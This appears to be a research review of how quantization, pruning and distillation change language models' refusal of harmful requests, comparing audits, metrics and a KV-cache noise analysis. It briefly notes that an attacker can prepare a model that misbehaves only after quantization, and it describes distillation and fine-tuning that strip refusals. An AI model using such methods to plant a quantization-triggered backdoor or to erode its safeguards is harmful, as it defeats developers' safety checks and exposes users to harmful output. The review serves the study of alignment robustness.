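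The gap is even wider for the 2-bit GGUF build of Llama-3.2-1B. Its refusal rate dropped by 56.8 points by the keyword list and 2.3 by the judge. The judge counted 97.7 per cent of its replies as refusals, while the keyword list matched 36.8 per cent. The keyword drop mostly reflects a change in how the refusals were worded. Across the study, the two scores differ by at least 20 points in 23 of the 51 rows.

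Kadadekar reports no hidden danger among GGUF builds at 4 bits or more. The one borderline case is the 4-bit file of Llama-3.2-3B, which lost 0.9 points of BERTScore and exactly 10.0 points of refusal by keyword. It should count as a hidden danger under the paper's wording of the rule, but its refusal rate did not change when scored by the judge. The judge-scored refusal rate moved by at most 2.7 points in any GGUF build at 4 bits or more. This fits Kaya's result that llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format shifted neither of the two models tested.

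The evidence for the large drops in AWQ and GPTQ builds is stronger. Across these builds, refusal averaged 34.5 points below the baseline with Gemma as the judge and 34.4 points below with the second judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Kadadekar also writes that the second judge changed none of the ten classifications, but this is hard to reconcile with the GGUF rows, which already miss the threshold with Gemma as the judge.

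### What the quality scores measure

BERTScore and ROUGE-L are weak measures of capability because they measure how closely a reply resembles a reference text, not whether it is right. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the reply and the reference share in the same order. If the reference is "The treaty was signed in 1848", the wrong answer "The treaty was signed in 1884" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83, while the correct answer "1848" shares one word and scores 0.29. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context instead of requiring exact matches, but it still measures similarity to the reference.

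A change in length or layout can therefore raise the score of a model that hasn't improved. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B gained 27.3 points of ROUGE-L and 18.3 of coherence, and rounding a model's weights is very unlikely to have made it that much better. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, Kadadekar's report on the quality data, calls the gains in the AWQ and GPTQ builds of this model artifacts of degenerate output.

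Kadadekar's rule counts any increase in quality as a pass. If "stable" meant within 2 points in either direction, only five of the nine hidden dangers would remain: the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and the 3-bit GGUF build of Llama-3.2-1B. One of those five, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B, had an unchanged BERTScore but gained 17.7 points on ROUGE-L and 12.1 on coherence. A developer who treated sudden improvements as suspicious would have examined that build more closely.

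Chimeraforge also concludes that safety degrades faster than quality, because refusal rate moved by more points than BERTScore in 37 of the 45 compressed builds. That count includes builds whose refusal rate rose, such as the 6-bit Mistral build with the most extreme ratio, 262 to 1. Its refusal rate rose by 5 points while its BERTScore barely moved. Points of BERTScore and points of refusal also measure different things, so comparing the sizes of the changes doesn't show whether safety or quality suffered more.

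Accuracy on exam questions would be a better test of the shortcut. Kadadekar tested every build on 485 questions from MMLU and ARC, but the paper doesn't compare those scores with refusal rates. Two model cards hosted by the company FriendliAI list the scores for two 4-bit builds from the study, apparently the GPTQ and AWQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| | MMLU | ARC | AdvBench refusal, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
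| First card (FriendliAI), apparently GPTQ | 46.7% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| Companion card (FriendliAI), apparently AWQ | 55.4% | 67.5% | 91.0% |

The build that refused 27 points less often scored higher on ARC but lower on MMLU, so a developer's choice between the two builds would have depended on the benchmark. The ARC difference is small enough to be noise. If these are the Qwen builds, both also lost about 13 points of BERTScore, so a quality check would have flagged both anyway. Using capability scores to judge whether alignment has survived still needs a proper test that measures accuracy instead of text similarity.

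### Formats and the programs that run them

Chimeraforge lists judge figures for 41 of the 45 compressed builds, all except the AWQ and GPTQ builds of the two 7B models. They show a drop of at least 16 points in all seven remaining AWQ and GPTQ builds, and no drop of 10 points or more in any of the 34 GGUF builds.

Kadadekar ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, but ran the baselines and all other GGUF files in Ollama, which uses llama.cpp. This weakens the evidence against AWQ and GPTQ, because the compression format was not the only difference. If the two programs wrapped prompts differently or stopped replies at different points, that would affect exactly the rows that lost the most refusals. The jumps in ROUGE-L also look more like a change in reply format than an effect of rounding. Measuring refusal in the 16-bit originals in Transformers would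 separate the effect of the program from the effect of compression.

The program probably isn't the whole explanation. Both 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B ran in Transformers, yet the drop measured by the judge was 29.5 points with GPTQ and 16.4 with AWQ. Kaya also ran the 16-bit originals of two models in both mlx-lm and llama.cpp, and found no significant difference in harmful or compliant replies (2.5 points for one model and 0.8 for the other). However, this test compared a different pair of programs, and Kaya sent both the same prompts as token numbers, so the wrapping could not differ.

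The three largest keyword drops in the table come from phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study. Small models often degrade more at 4 bits, so the Llama-3.2-1B results may not tell us much about larger models. Phi-2 is a poor test of whether safety training survives, because Microsoft released it in 2023 as a base model, without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Chimeraforge nevertheless describes all the models as chat or instruct variants. The 16-bit phi-2 still refused about 59 per cent of the prompts by keyword, but those refusals probably came from its pretraining text or from the way Ollama presented the prompts, and switching to a different program could easily remove them.

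That leaves Llama-3.2-3B as the clearest case. Meta trained it to refuse, and its BERTScore held steady, but its refusal rate fell by more than 20 points by both the keyword list and the judge. The mismatch in programs applies to it too.

### Thirty-six correlations and Simpson's paradox

Kadadekar also measured whether quality and safety rise and fall together across builds of the same model. For each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Kadadekar describes this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Here is a made-up example with two models and three builds of each.

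| Build | Quality score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, build 1 | 50 | 70% |
| Model A, build 2 | 52 | 66% |
| Model A, build 3 | 54 | 62% |
| Model B, build 1 | 70 | 95% |
| Model B, build 2 | 72 | 91% |
| Model B, build 3 | 74 | 87% |

Within each model, refusal drops by 4 points whenever quality rises by 2, a correlation of −1. Across all six builds the correlation is +0.91, because model B scores higher on both measures. A developer who relied on the +0.91 correlation would pick the build with the highest quality score, which for either model is the build that refuses least.

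Kadadekar's data differ slightly in that the trends within models run in opposite directions and mostly cancel out when combined. Across all the builds, the correlation between BERTScore and refusal is only about 0.13. This is still a good reason not to approve a build based on a correlation measured across several models.

The 36 sign changes are weaker evidence than they sound. If quality and refusal were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative. All six models would have the same sign in only about one in 32 pairings, so about 35 of the 36 would show mixed signs by chance. The 36 pairings also appear to be only 18 pairs of measures, each counted twice, once with raw scores and once with changes from the baseline. Subtracting a model's baseline from all its scores doesn't change the correlation within that model.

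Chimeraforge calculates each correlation from only five to eight builds of a model. With eight builds, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant. Between BERTScore and refusal measured by keyword, only the correlation for Qwen2.5-1.5B (+0.94) is significant. Coherence gives better evidence that the relationship differs between models. Its correlation with refusal is −0.92 for Llama-3.2-3B and +0.77 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and both are significant before correction for the many correlations tested.

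When the analysis looks only at changes within models, one relationship does hold: builds whose ROUGE-L rose tended to refuse less according to the judge, with a correlation of −0.63. The quality scores therefore contained some information about refusal, but a developer would have been wrong to take higher scores as reassurance.

### An audit that found little harm

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) conclude that ordinary quantization usually does not harm safety. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1. This gave 161 configurations, with about 2,000 replies each. A panel of six judge models labelled the replies.

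At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clear damage was mainly in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before quantization and whose attack success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent. All the 4-bit builds used AWQ, the format in which Kadadekar found hidden dangers in three of five models.

Raising the temperature often changed the average attack success rate only modestly, but it made decisions on individual requests much less stable, with the instability measure reaching 53.0 per cent at temperature 1. Larsen also found that labels were less stable at higher temperatures in uncompressed models, although compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 per cent. Larsen suspects that the higher temperature made some replies too incoherent to help with the harmful request.

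Prasad and Pal also tested whether quantization and temperature together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Their index, which is positive when this happens, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, so the two did not consistently amplify each other's damage.

A steady or lower attack success rate doesn't show that a compressed model has kept its alignment, though, because the model may also refuse harmless requests more often, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B did.

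### Why the audits disagree

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks. They used four methods that quantize a finished model and two that continue training it with rounding in place. Both kinds could weaken safety, and no method was consistently best across benchmarks, precisions and models. AWQ was among the methods that did well at 4 bits, which again contrasts with Kadadekar's result.

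Kharinaev and colleagues also wrote 1,067 safety questions and published human labels for 4,268 answers. That is four answers per question, too few to cover 66 variants. According to Kaya, a model judge scored the variants, with the human labels as a check.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, report that every quantization technique they tested weakened safety. They found larger losses in methods that quantize a finished model than in methods that involve further training, while Kharinaev and colleagues found the reverse. The effects of further training depend on the training text as well as the rounding, so two studies that use different text could easily rank the methods differently.

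Results can also vary a good deal within the same format. Kaya and Kadadekar both tested AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B, but their results were very different.

| | Kaya | Kadadekar |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | compliance +1.0 points, not significant | refusal −22.7 points |
| GPTQ | compliance −5.2 points | refusal −20.9 points |
| Conversion software | mlx-lm | AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ |
| Weights that share a scale | 64 | 128 |
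| Prompts | jailbreaks | direct harmful requests and jailbreaks |
| Original's behaviour | complied with 45% | refused about 100%, by the judge |

Kaya's GPTQ build became more cautious, while Kadadekar's lost a fifth of its refusals. Kadadekar's builds use larger groups, which allow bigger rounding errors. Each build has its own rounding error, which determined the direction of the shift in Kaya's experiments. The prompts also matter, because a model that refuses every request can only lose refusals, while one that complies with 45 per cent of them can move in either direction.

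Conversion can also fail outright. Loss rose by 9.3 nats per token in Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B, which multiplies perplexity by more than 10,000, and Kaya left the build out of the analysis. An audit that included such a build would record a huge change in safety behaviour, but any capability test would reveal the failed conversion.

The choice of judge can account for much of the remaining difference. Of the 41 builds with both scores, 13 lost at least 10 points of refusal when scored by keyword, but only seven did when scored by the judge. Prasad and Pal's panel of six models is less affected by any one judge's biases, but it measured attack success rather than refusal, and a build can refuse less often without giving more useful answers to harmful requests.

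### Usually harmless, but hard to predict

Quantization usually does little harm to safety, but a good quality score can't establish that a particular build is safe. Even if few builds lose their refusals, quality scores don't reliably identify which ones do.

Suppose that 10 of 100 quantized builds have lost many of their refusals, and that all 100 pass a quality test. A developer who picks at random from the builds that passed has a 10 per cent chance of getting a bad one, the same as before the test. The quality test would be useful as a safety check only if bad builds failed it more often than good ones.

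Chimeraforge's figures allow a rough version of this calculation. The table groups the 41 builds by whether their BERTScore dropped by more than 2 points, and shows how many in each group had refusal fall by at least 10 points.

| | Builds | Lost refusals, by judge | Lost refusals, by keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on quality | 33 | 5 (15%) | 8 (24%) |
| Failed on quality | 8 | 2 (25%) | 5 (63%) |
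| All | 41 | 7 (17%) | 13 (32%) |

According to the judge's labels, most builds kept their refusals, which agrees with Prasad and Pal's conclusion. Passing the quality test lowered the risk of lost refusals only from 17 to 15 per cent, which agrees with Kadadekar's conclusion. When refusals were identified by keyword, builds that failed the quality test were more likely to have lost refusals, but about a quarter of those that passed had lost them too. The numbers are small, and the difference in programs also affects them.

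Knowing the format would have helped much more than knowing the quality score, since all seven of the judge's cases were AWQ or GPTQ builds. But that pattern doesn't hold in other studies. Kaya's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B and most of Prasad and Pal's 4-bit builds are exceptions. A developer could reasonably expect an ordinary 4-bit build of a strongly aligned model to keep most of its refusals, but would still have to test the build to know whether it did.

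The expectation also applies only to builds that nobody has tampered with. An attacker can exploit rounding by preparing a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantizes it.

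## Do pruning and distillation affect capability and alignment differently from quantization?

Pruning and distillation can alter a model far more than quantization does. *UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested all three methods on the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured capability and alignment on the same compressed models.

For pruning, they used Wanda and SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Both methods removed half of the weights, using either unstructured or 2:4 pruning. Unstructured pruning can delete any weight, while 2:4 pruning deletes two in each group of four neighbouring weights, which lets some chips run the model faster. For quantization, they used AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits, and SmoothQuant with 8-bit weights and activations.

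They also tested three distilled students. Nvidia made two, called Minitron, by cutting Llama-3.1-8B roughly in half and training what was left to imitate the original. Minitron-Depth has half the layers, while Minitron-Width has narrower layers. The third is a Low-Rank Clone of Qwen2.5-7B, made by gradually shrinking the teacher's weight matrices during distillation.

The study counts 12 datasets as tests of capability. Six test knowledge and common sense, three test reasoning, one tests instruction following, and one is a multilingual version of MMLU. The twelfth is BBQ, which most other studies treat as a test of alignment. The study counts another 30 datasets, from the TrustLLM benchmark, as tests of reliability, which covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. The safety score is the average of three tests, which measure how well a model refuses harmful requests,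 resists jailbreaks, and avoids excessive caution on XSTest.

The table gives each result as a percentage of the original model's. "All capability" is the average of the four capability scores, calculated from the published figures. The last column is one of the three parts of the safety score.

| Build | Knowledge | Reasoning | All capability | Safety | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
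| Llama, AWQ | 100 | 87 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama, SmoothQuant | 97 | 88 | 91 | 102 | 100 |
| Llama, GPTQ | 100 | 81 | 90 | 84 | 102 |
| Llama, SparseGPT unstructured | 86 | 48 | 74 | 101 | 92 |
| Llama, Minitron-Width | 95 | 61 | 67 | 84 | 41 |
| Llama, Wanda unstructured | 84 | 40 | 66 | 101 | 90 |
| Llama, Minitron-Depth | 92 | 47 | 64 | 86 | 41 |
| Llama, SparseGPT 2:4 | 68 | 30 | 52 | 99 | 79 |
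| Llama, Wanda 2:4 | 61 | 31 | 47 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen, AWQ | 99 | 95 | 99 | 93 | 98 |
| Qwen, GPTQ | 99 | 99 | 96 | 87 | 97 |
| Qwen, SmoothQuant | 100 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 99 |
| Qwen, Wanda unstructured | 90 | 79 | 87 | 77 | 94 |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 92 | 57 | 84 | 72 | 89 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT unstructured | 93 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 90 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT 2:4 | 85 | 47 | 67 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen, Wanda 2:4 | 83 | 51 | 67 | 89 | 92 |

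The quantized builds score highest on capability for both models, but the order of the builds is different on safety. For Llama, GPTQ ranks third of nine on capability and eighth on safety. For Qwen, 2:4 pruning with Wanda ranks last of eight on capability and fourth on safety. Across all 17 builds, von Rad and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.04 between capability and safety. Capability's correlations with fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) are also too weak to be significant, while those with truthfulness, robustness and ethics are between 0.73 and 0.90. They conclude that retained capability is a weak indicator of safety.

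### What the safety average hides

The jailbreak scores look unreliable. Thirteen of the 19 published values, including those for the two original models, also appear to two decimal places among the scores for refusing harmful requests. Both original models have a jailbreak score of 86.97 per cent, but no whole number of replies to the test's 1,300 prompts gives that percentage. Some of the values were probably copied from the wrong column. The automatic judge also agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 jailbreak replies.

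Including XSTest in the overall safety score can also hide a drop in refusals of harmful requests, because a build that refuses fewer requests of every kind can gain back on XSTest the points it loses on harmful requests. The 2:4 Wanda build of Llama refused 59.5 per cent of harmful requests, down from 87.0, but its XSTest score rose from 57 to 65. Its published jailbreak score also rose, so its overall safety score is 96.

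In the published figures, refusal of harmful requests on its own follows capability closely. Its rank correlation with the capability average is about 0.83 across the 17 builds, and 0.67 without the six quantized builds. Pruning and distillation mostly reduced both capability and refusal, while quantization mostly preserved them. Among the quantized builds, however, capability did not predict refusal. All six kept between 97 and 102 per cent of the original's refusals, and the most capable were not the ones that kept the most.

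The choice of capability test can affect whether a developer notices a loss of alignment. Minitron-Depth scored 60.9 per cent on MMLU, almost the same as the original model's 61.4, while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87 to 36 per cent. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed this, but one who also tested instruction-following would have had a warning, because that score fell by half.

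The fairness scores are also hard to use. On one of the tests, which asks models to predict people's incomes, *UNICOMP* marks lower values as better, but its formula gives higher values a better score. Low-Rank Clone's fairness score of 124, the highest of any build, comes almost entirely from that test.

### Two comparisons from 2024

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compared pruning with quantization on three models with 13 billion weights each. It used MMLU to test capability and eight measures of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. At 8 bits, no score fell by as much as 3 points, while 2:4 pruning lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three measures. For Llama-2-13B-chat, no score fell by more than 5 points at 4 bits either, and the GPTQ version's ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3.

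At 3 bits, GPTQ lowered the MMLU score by about 8 points and the toxicity score by about 50. The 3-bit model answered 80 per cent of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10 to 60 per cent for less compressed versions. Hong and colleagues think it could no longer follow instructions, including the one in the system prompt to avoid toxic content.

Later work supports Hong and colleagues' preference for quantization over pruning but weakens their reassurance about 4-bit quantization. Kadadekar found individual 4-bit builds that had lost a fifth or more of their refusals. Hong and colleagues might not have detected such a loss, because their refusal rate counts any reply outside the expected set of answers, whether the model declined or misunderstood the question.

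Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, evaluated 144 versions of Llama-2 and of Tülu-2, an instruction-tuned model based on it. They measured toxicity in generated text and representational harm, meaning stereotyped choices between groups of people on tests such as BBQ. Toxicity fell as pruning became heavier, but only because the text became incoherent. Models pruned by magnitude had toxicity scores near zero when their output was no longer language. Representational harm mostly stayed the same or rose.

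They also tested for dialect bias by comparing perplexity on African American English and standard English. Compression raised perplexity on both without narrowing the gap. Even a model with half its weights removed predicted standard English better than the uncompressed model predicted African American English.

Neither study included distillation. *LLMCBench* (2024), another early benchmark of compression methods, tested only robustness and truthfulness as measures of trustworthiness. *UNICOMP* therefore mainly adds to this work by testing distilled models alongside models compressed by other methods on a much wider set of alignment tests.

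### Half the weights or a quarter of the bits

Storing weights in 4 bits compresses a model about twice as much as removing 50 per cent of its 16-bit weights. A 2:4 format keeps two 16-bit weights out of every four and needs 2 bits to record the position of each, which makes 36 bits for four original weights, or 9 bits per weight. Unstructured pruning that uses one bit per weight to mark which weights remain would have to remove about 80 per cent of them to reach 4 bits per original weight. Xu, Gupta and colleagues stopped at 60 per cent because text quality deteriorated drastically beyond that.

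Pruned model files often don't shrink, because the program stores the zeroed weights like any other number. These figures for Llama-3.1-8B come from *UNICOMP*.

| Build | File size | Peak memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0 GB | 20.4 GB | 41,498 |
| Wanda, unstructured | 15.0 GB | 20.4 GB | 42,337 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 15.0 GB | 20.4 GB | 71,194 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 5.4 GB | 10.5 GB | 41,562 |
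| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 8.5 GB | 20.3 GB | 55,109 |
| Minitron-Width | 8.5 GB | 13.7 GB | 68,595 |

In these tests, unstructured pruning removed a quarter or more of Llama's capability and saved no memory. Quantization would have an even larger advantage at equal file size, but might not at equal speed, because the 2:4 model was much faster than the 4-bit one. Hong and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by testing 2:4 pruning against 8-bit quantization, and quantization still kept more of the original model's behaviour.

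### Recovery training and calibration

Developers often retrain a pruned model briefly to repair it, and the text they train it on can determine how often it refuses requests. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The original models refused 66 to 97 per cent of unsafe XSTest prompts, and the pruned models refused 29 to 51 per cent. The pruned models also lost almost all of their ability to call functions and do mathematics.

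The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97 per cent of unsafe prompts and 51 per cent of harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues retrained a pruned version of it on a million tokens, using different mixtures of text. When the mixture included the original model's refusals, the pruned model became overcautious again and refused 59 per cent of harmless prompts. When the mixture had no safety examples, it refused only 50 per cent of unsafe prompts and 6 per cent of harmless ones.

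Yet the two repaired models kept 67 and 68 per cent of the original's knowledge score. Their combined safety scores, which average the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones, were 96 and 99 per cent of the original's. The models look nearly identical on these scores, although one of them answers half of the unsafe prompts.

The order of pruning and instruction tuning also matters. Xu, Gupta and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove half of Llama-2-7B's weights, either before or after instruction tuning. On MMLU, the version pruned first scored 41.5 per cent and the version tuned first scored 39.6. On TruthfulQA, the version pruned first scored 36.5 per cent and the version tuned first scored 57.5, almost matching the unpruned model's 57.7.

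The choice of calibration text can also change a compressed model's scores without any retraining. When Hong and colleagues drew new random calibration samples, some trustworthiness scores of GPTQ builds varied by more than 5 points at 4 bits and by up to 15 at 3 bits. Von Rad and colleagues replaced SparseGPT's usual web text with mathematics and science questions, which raised the pruned Llama's GSM8K score from 36.9 to 55.0 per cent. They reported only capability scores for the recalibrated builds, so the effect on refusal is unknown.

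A developer can also choose calibration prompts to protect refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) uses harmful and harmless prompts to find the parts of a network that matter for alignment, and leaves them unpruned. With 30 per cent pruning, all three models tested refused more jailbreak prompts than under a similar method without this protection. A pruned model's poor safety result may therefore be due more to the calibration prompts than to pruning itself.

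### What a distilled student learns

A student has its own weights, so it doesn't automatically inherit the teacher's refusals. If its training text contains no harmful requests, training doesn't directly reward refusals. Testing the teacher therefore reveals little about how often the student will refuse.

This may explain the Minitron results. Nvidia's public Minitron versions of Llama-3.1-8B are base models, without chat training. If von Rad and colleagues used those, the students refused so little because they had never been trained to refuse, and comparing them with a chat model was unfair.

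Distillation can also make a student model that already refuses harmful requests stop refusing them. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models, each to imitate a larger model from the same family, on about 15,000 harmless instructions. They formatted the training text either as a chat or as plain text, but always tested the students in chat format. The table shows attack success rates for each student on the benchmark where it worsened most.

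| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

The students' usefulness scores, measured by ROUGE-L, rose in every case. Among the distilled students, they rose most with the chat format, which also harmed refusal the most.

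For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions did as much harm as distillation, so the teacher was probably not the cause. Gemma's attack success rate was 18.3 per cent when only the student used the chat format, and reached 51.4 per cent only when the teacher used it too. This suggests that the student's chat format, which Budathoki and colleagues blame, is not the full explanation.

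Training a model to imitate a specialist model can have the same effect. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on the answers of Meditron-7B, a medical model. The student gave unsafe replies to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 33 for its teacher and 23 for Llama before the training. The student was no smaller than its teacher, so this wasn't compression, but a smaller student trained on similar answers would face the same risk.

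Including refusals in the training examples doesn't guarantee a safe student either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to teach students to resist jailbreaks by training them on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded against the teacher only 3.1 per cent of the time, yet the students became less safe. *SafeSteer* (2026) had more success with a teacher steered to refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. The students learned to refuse harmful requests without copying the teacher's excessive caution.

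A student can pick up its teacher's traits even when the training text doesn't show them. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work in which a student acquired a modified teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect known as subliminal learning. Checking the training examples for harmful content therefore can't replace testing the student.

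## Why can refusal fail while perplexity barely moves?

Perplexity averages a model's predictions over thousands of tokens, while a refusal is a single decision that one small error can reverse. Xu and colleagues propose that perplexity depends on all the dimensions of a model's activations, but refusal depends on a few directions, where the signal may be so weak that rounding errors obscure it. They developed the idea for the KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, and tested it on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights.

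### A weak signal in a few directions

Let h be a list of d activations, and suppose that quantization adds a random error with variance σ² to each. The energy of the signal is ‖h‖², the sum of the squared activations, and the expected energy of the noise is dσ². Their ratio is the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR_full = ‖h‖² / (dσ²)

Suppose that refusal depends on only r directions, and that the part of h along them has energy ‖h_S‖². The noise is equally strong in every direction, so its energy along these is rσ²:

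SNR_S = ‖h_S‖² / (rσ²)

Now let α be the energy per refusal direction divided by the average energy per dimension:

α = (‖h_S‖² / r) / (‖h‖² / d)

Dividing the second signal-to-noise ratio by the first gives exactly α, so

SNR_S = α × SNR_full

For example, suppose 1,000 activations have a total energy of 1,000, and the single refusal direction has an energy of 0.01. The average energy per dimension is 1, so α is 0.01. With a noise variance of 0.001, SNR_full is 1,000 and SNR_S is 10. Storing the cache with two fewer bits multiplies the variance by about 16, which lowers the ratios to 62.5 and 0.625. The typical error along the refusal direction is now 0.13, larger than the signal of 0.1, although the activations as a whole are still far stronger than the noise.

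Refusal is unusually fragile only if its directions have below-average energy, no matter how few directions there are. If they had average energy, α would be 1 and refusal would be no more fragile than anything else, and with more energy it would be better protected. Xu and colleagues prove this, but they assume a value for α instead of measuring it. They chose 0.001 to 0.01 because that range would fit the gap they saw between refusal and perplexity. Their claim that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise is therefore an assumption, although the abstract presents it as a finding.

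Energy is also an imperfect measure of what a model needs to refuse, because the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests matters more. Suppose harmful requests score 5.1 along the refusal direction and harmless ones score 4.9. The energy is high, about 25, but an error of 0.3 could still make a harmful request look harmless.

In a related check on quantized weights, Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much quantization error as others. This ratio is a different quantity from α. It shows only a modest gap, and it didn't distinguish the builds that lost their refusals from the others.

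### How one large channel can erase a small one

A channel is a fixed position in each key or value list. If all the channels in a layer share one scale, the channel with the widest range determines the size of the rounding step for all of them. With b bits, the step is that range divided by 2^b − 1.

Suppose an outlier channel has a range of 20, a channel that matters for refusal has a range of 2, and the cache uses 4 bits. If the two channels share a scale, the step is 20/15, or 1.33, so values in the refusal channel can land on only two or three allowed numbers. If the refusal channel had its own scale, its step would be 2/15, or 0.133. The mean squared error is the squared step divided by 12, so it would fall from 0.148 to 0.00148, a reduction of 1 − (2/20)² = 99%.

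If the refusal channel is itself the outlier, its own scale is the same as the shared one and the reduction is zero. With a range of 18 instead of 20, the reduction is only 0.19. The general formula is

reduction = 1 − (average squared range of the refusal channels) / (largest range)²

Xu and colleagues describe three ways refusal can fail. In "outlier-crushes-safety", refusal depends on channels with small values that share a scale with a large one, so finer scales should help. In "outlier-as-safety", refusal depends on the large channels themselves, so finer scales should do little. In "multi-layer dilution", many layers contribute to refusal, so repairing one isn't enough.

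Their diagnostic, Per-Channel Reduction (PCR), uses lost refusals in place of squared error:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with a scale per channel) / (refusals lost with one scale for the layer)

The tester first quantizes the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits, using at least 50 prompts, to find the layer where quantization removes the most refusals. The tester then calculates PCR at that layer, with as few as 20 prompts. In Mistral-7B, quantizing layer 3 removed 34.2 per cent of refusals with a shared scale and 7.9 per cent with separate scales, which gives a PCR of 77 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, quantizing the first layer removed 68.8 per cent with a shared scale and 31.2 per cent with separate scales, which gives a PCR of 55 per cent.

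The remedy for a PCR above 70 per cent is Group-64, which gives each block of 64 channels its own scale, and the remedy for a PCR below 30 per cent is to keep the critical layers at 16 bits. None of the 11 models scored below 50 per cent, so the study contains no clear example of outlier-as-safety.

The keys matter more than the values. Quantizing only the keys reproduced 76 to 102 per cent of the damage in eight of the nine main models, which fits KIVI's finding that the same channels stay large in the keys but not in the values.

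### Perplexity and refusal in eleven models

The table covers the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, one of the study's five benchmarks. The perplexity column shows each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text divided by its perplexity with a 16-bit cache. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show how many requests the model stopped refusing and how many it started refusing.

| Model and cache | Perplexity ratio | Refusal rate | Stopped refusing | Started refusing |
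|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 1.03 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 50 | 44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 bits | 1.10 | 72.7% → 72.7% | 40 | 40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 4 bits | 1.03 | 91.9% → 88.5% | 26 | 8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 1.26 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 96 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 4.8 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 8 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 9.1 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 252 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6,900 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 465 | 2 |

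Mistral-7B is the paper's main example of silent failure. It stopped refusing 50 requests, or 15.2 per cent of those it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. But it also began refusing 44 requests that it had previously answered, which the 15.2 per cent doesn't count. Harmless noise would produce a similar split.

Xu and colleagues present Llama-3.1-8B as the opposite case, because at 3 bits its perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31 but it lost only 1.7 per cent of its refusals. However, it also refused 30.4 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 7.6 per cent. Its behaviour had therefore changed a great deal, but their main measure doesn't count added refusals.

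Yi-1.5-9B provides the best evidence that refusal can fall while perplexity barely moves. At 4 bits, its perplexity rose by 3 per cent and its refusal rate fell by 3.5 points. The model stopped refusing 26 prompts and started refusing 8, a split that would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. At 3 bits, the refusal rate fell by 17 points, while the model refused harmless XSTest prompts no more often than before. But perplexity rose by 26 per cent at 3 bits, which a careful developer would notice.

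Across the study, perplexity usually changed before the refusal rate did. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by about 20 per cent or more in all 11 models, but the refusal rate on AdvBench changed by less than a point in five and rose by 3 to 5 points in two more.

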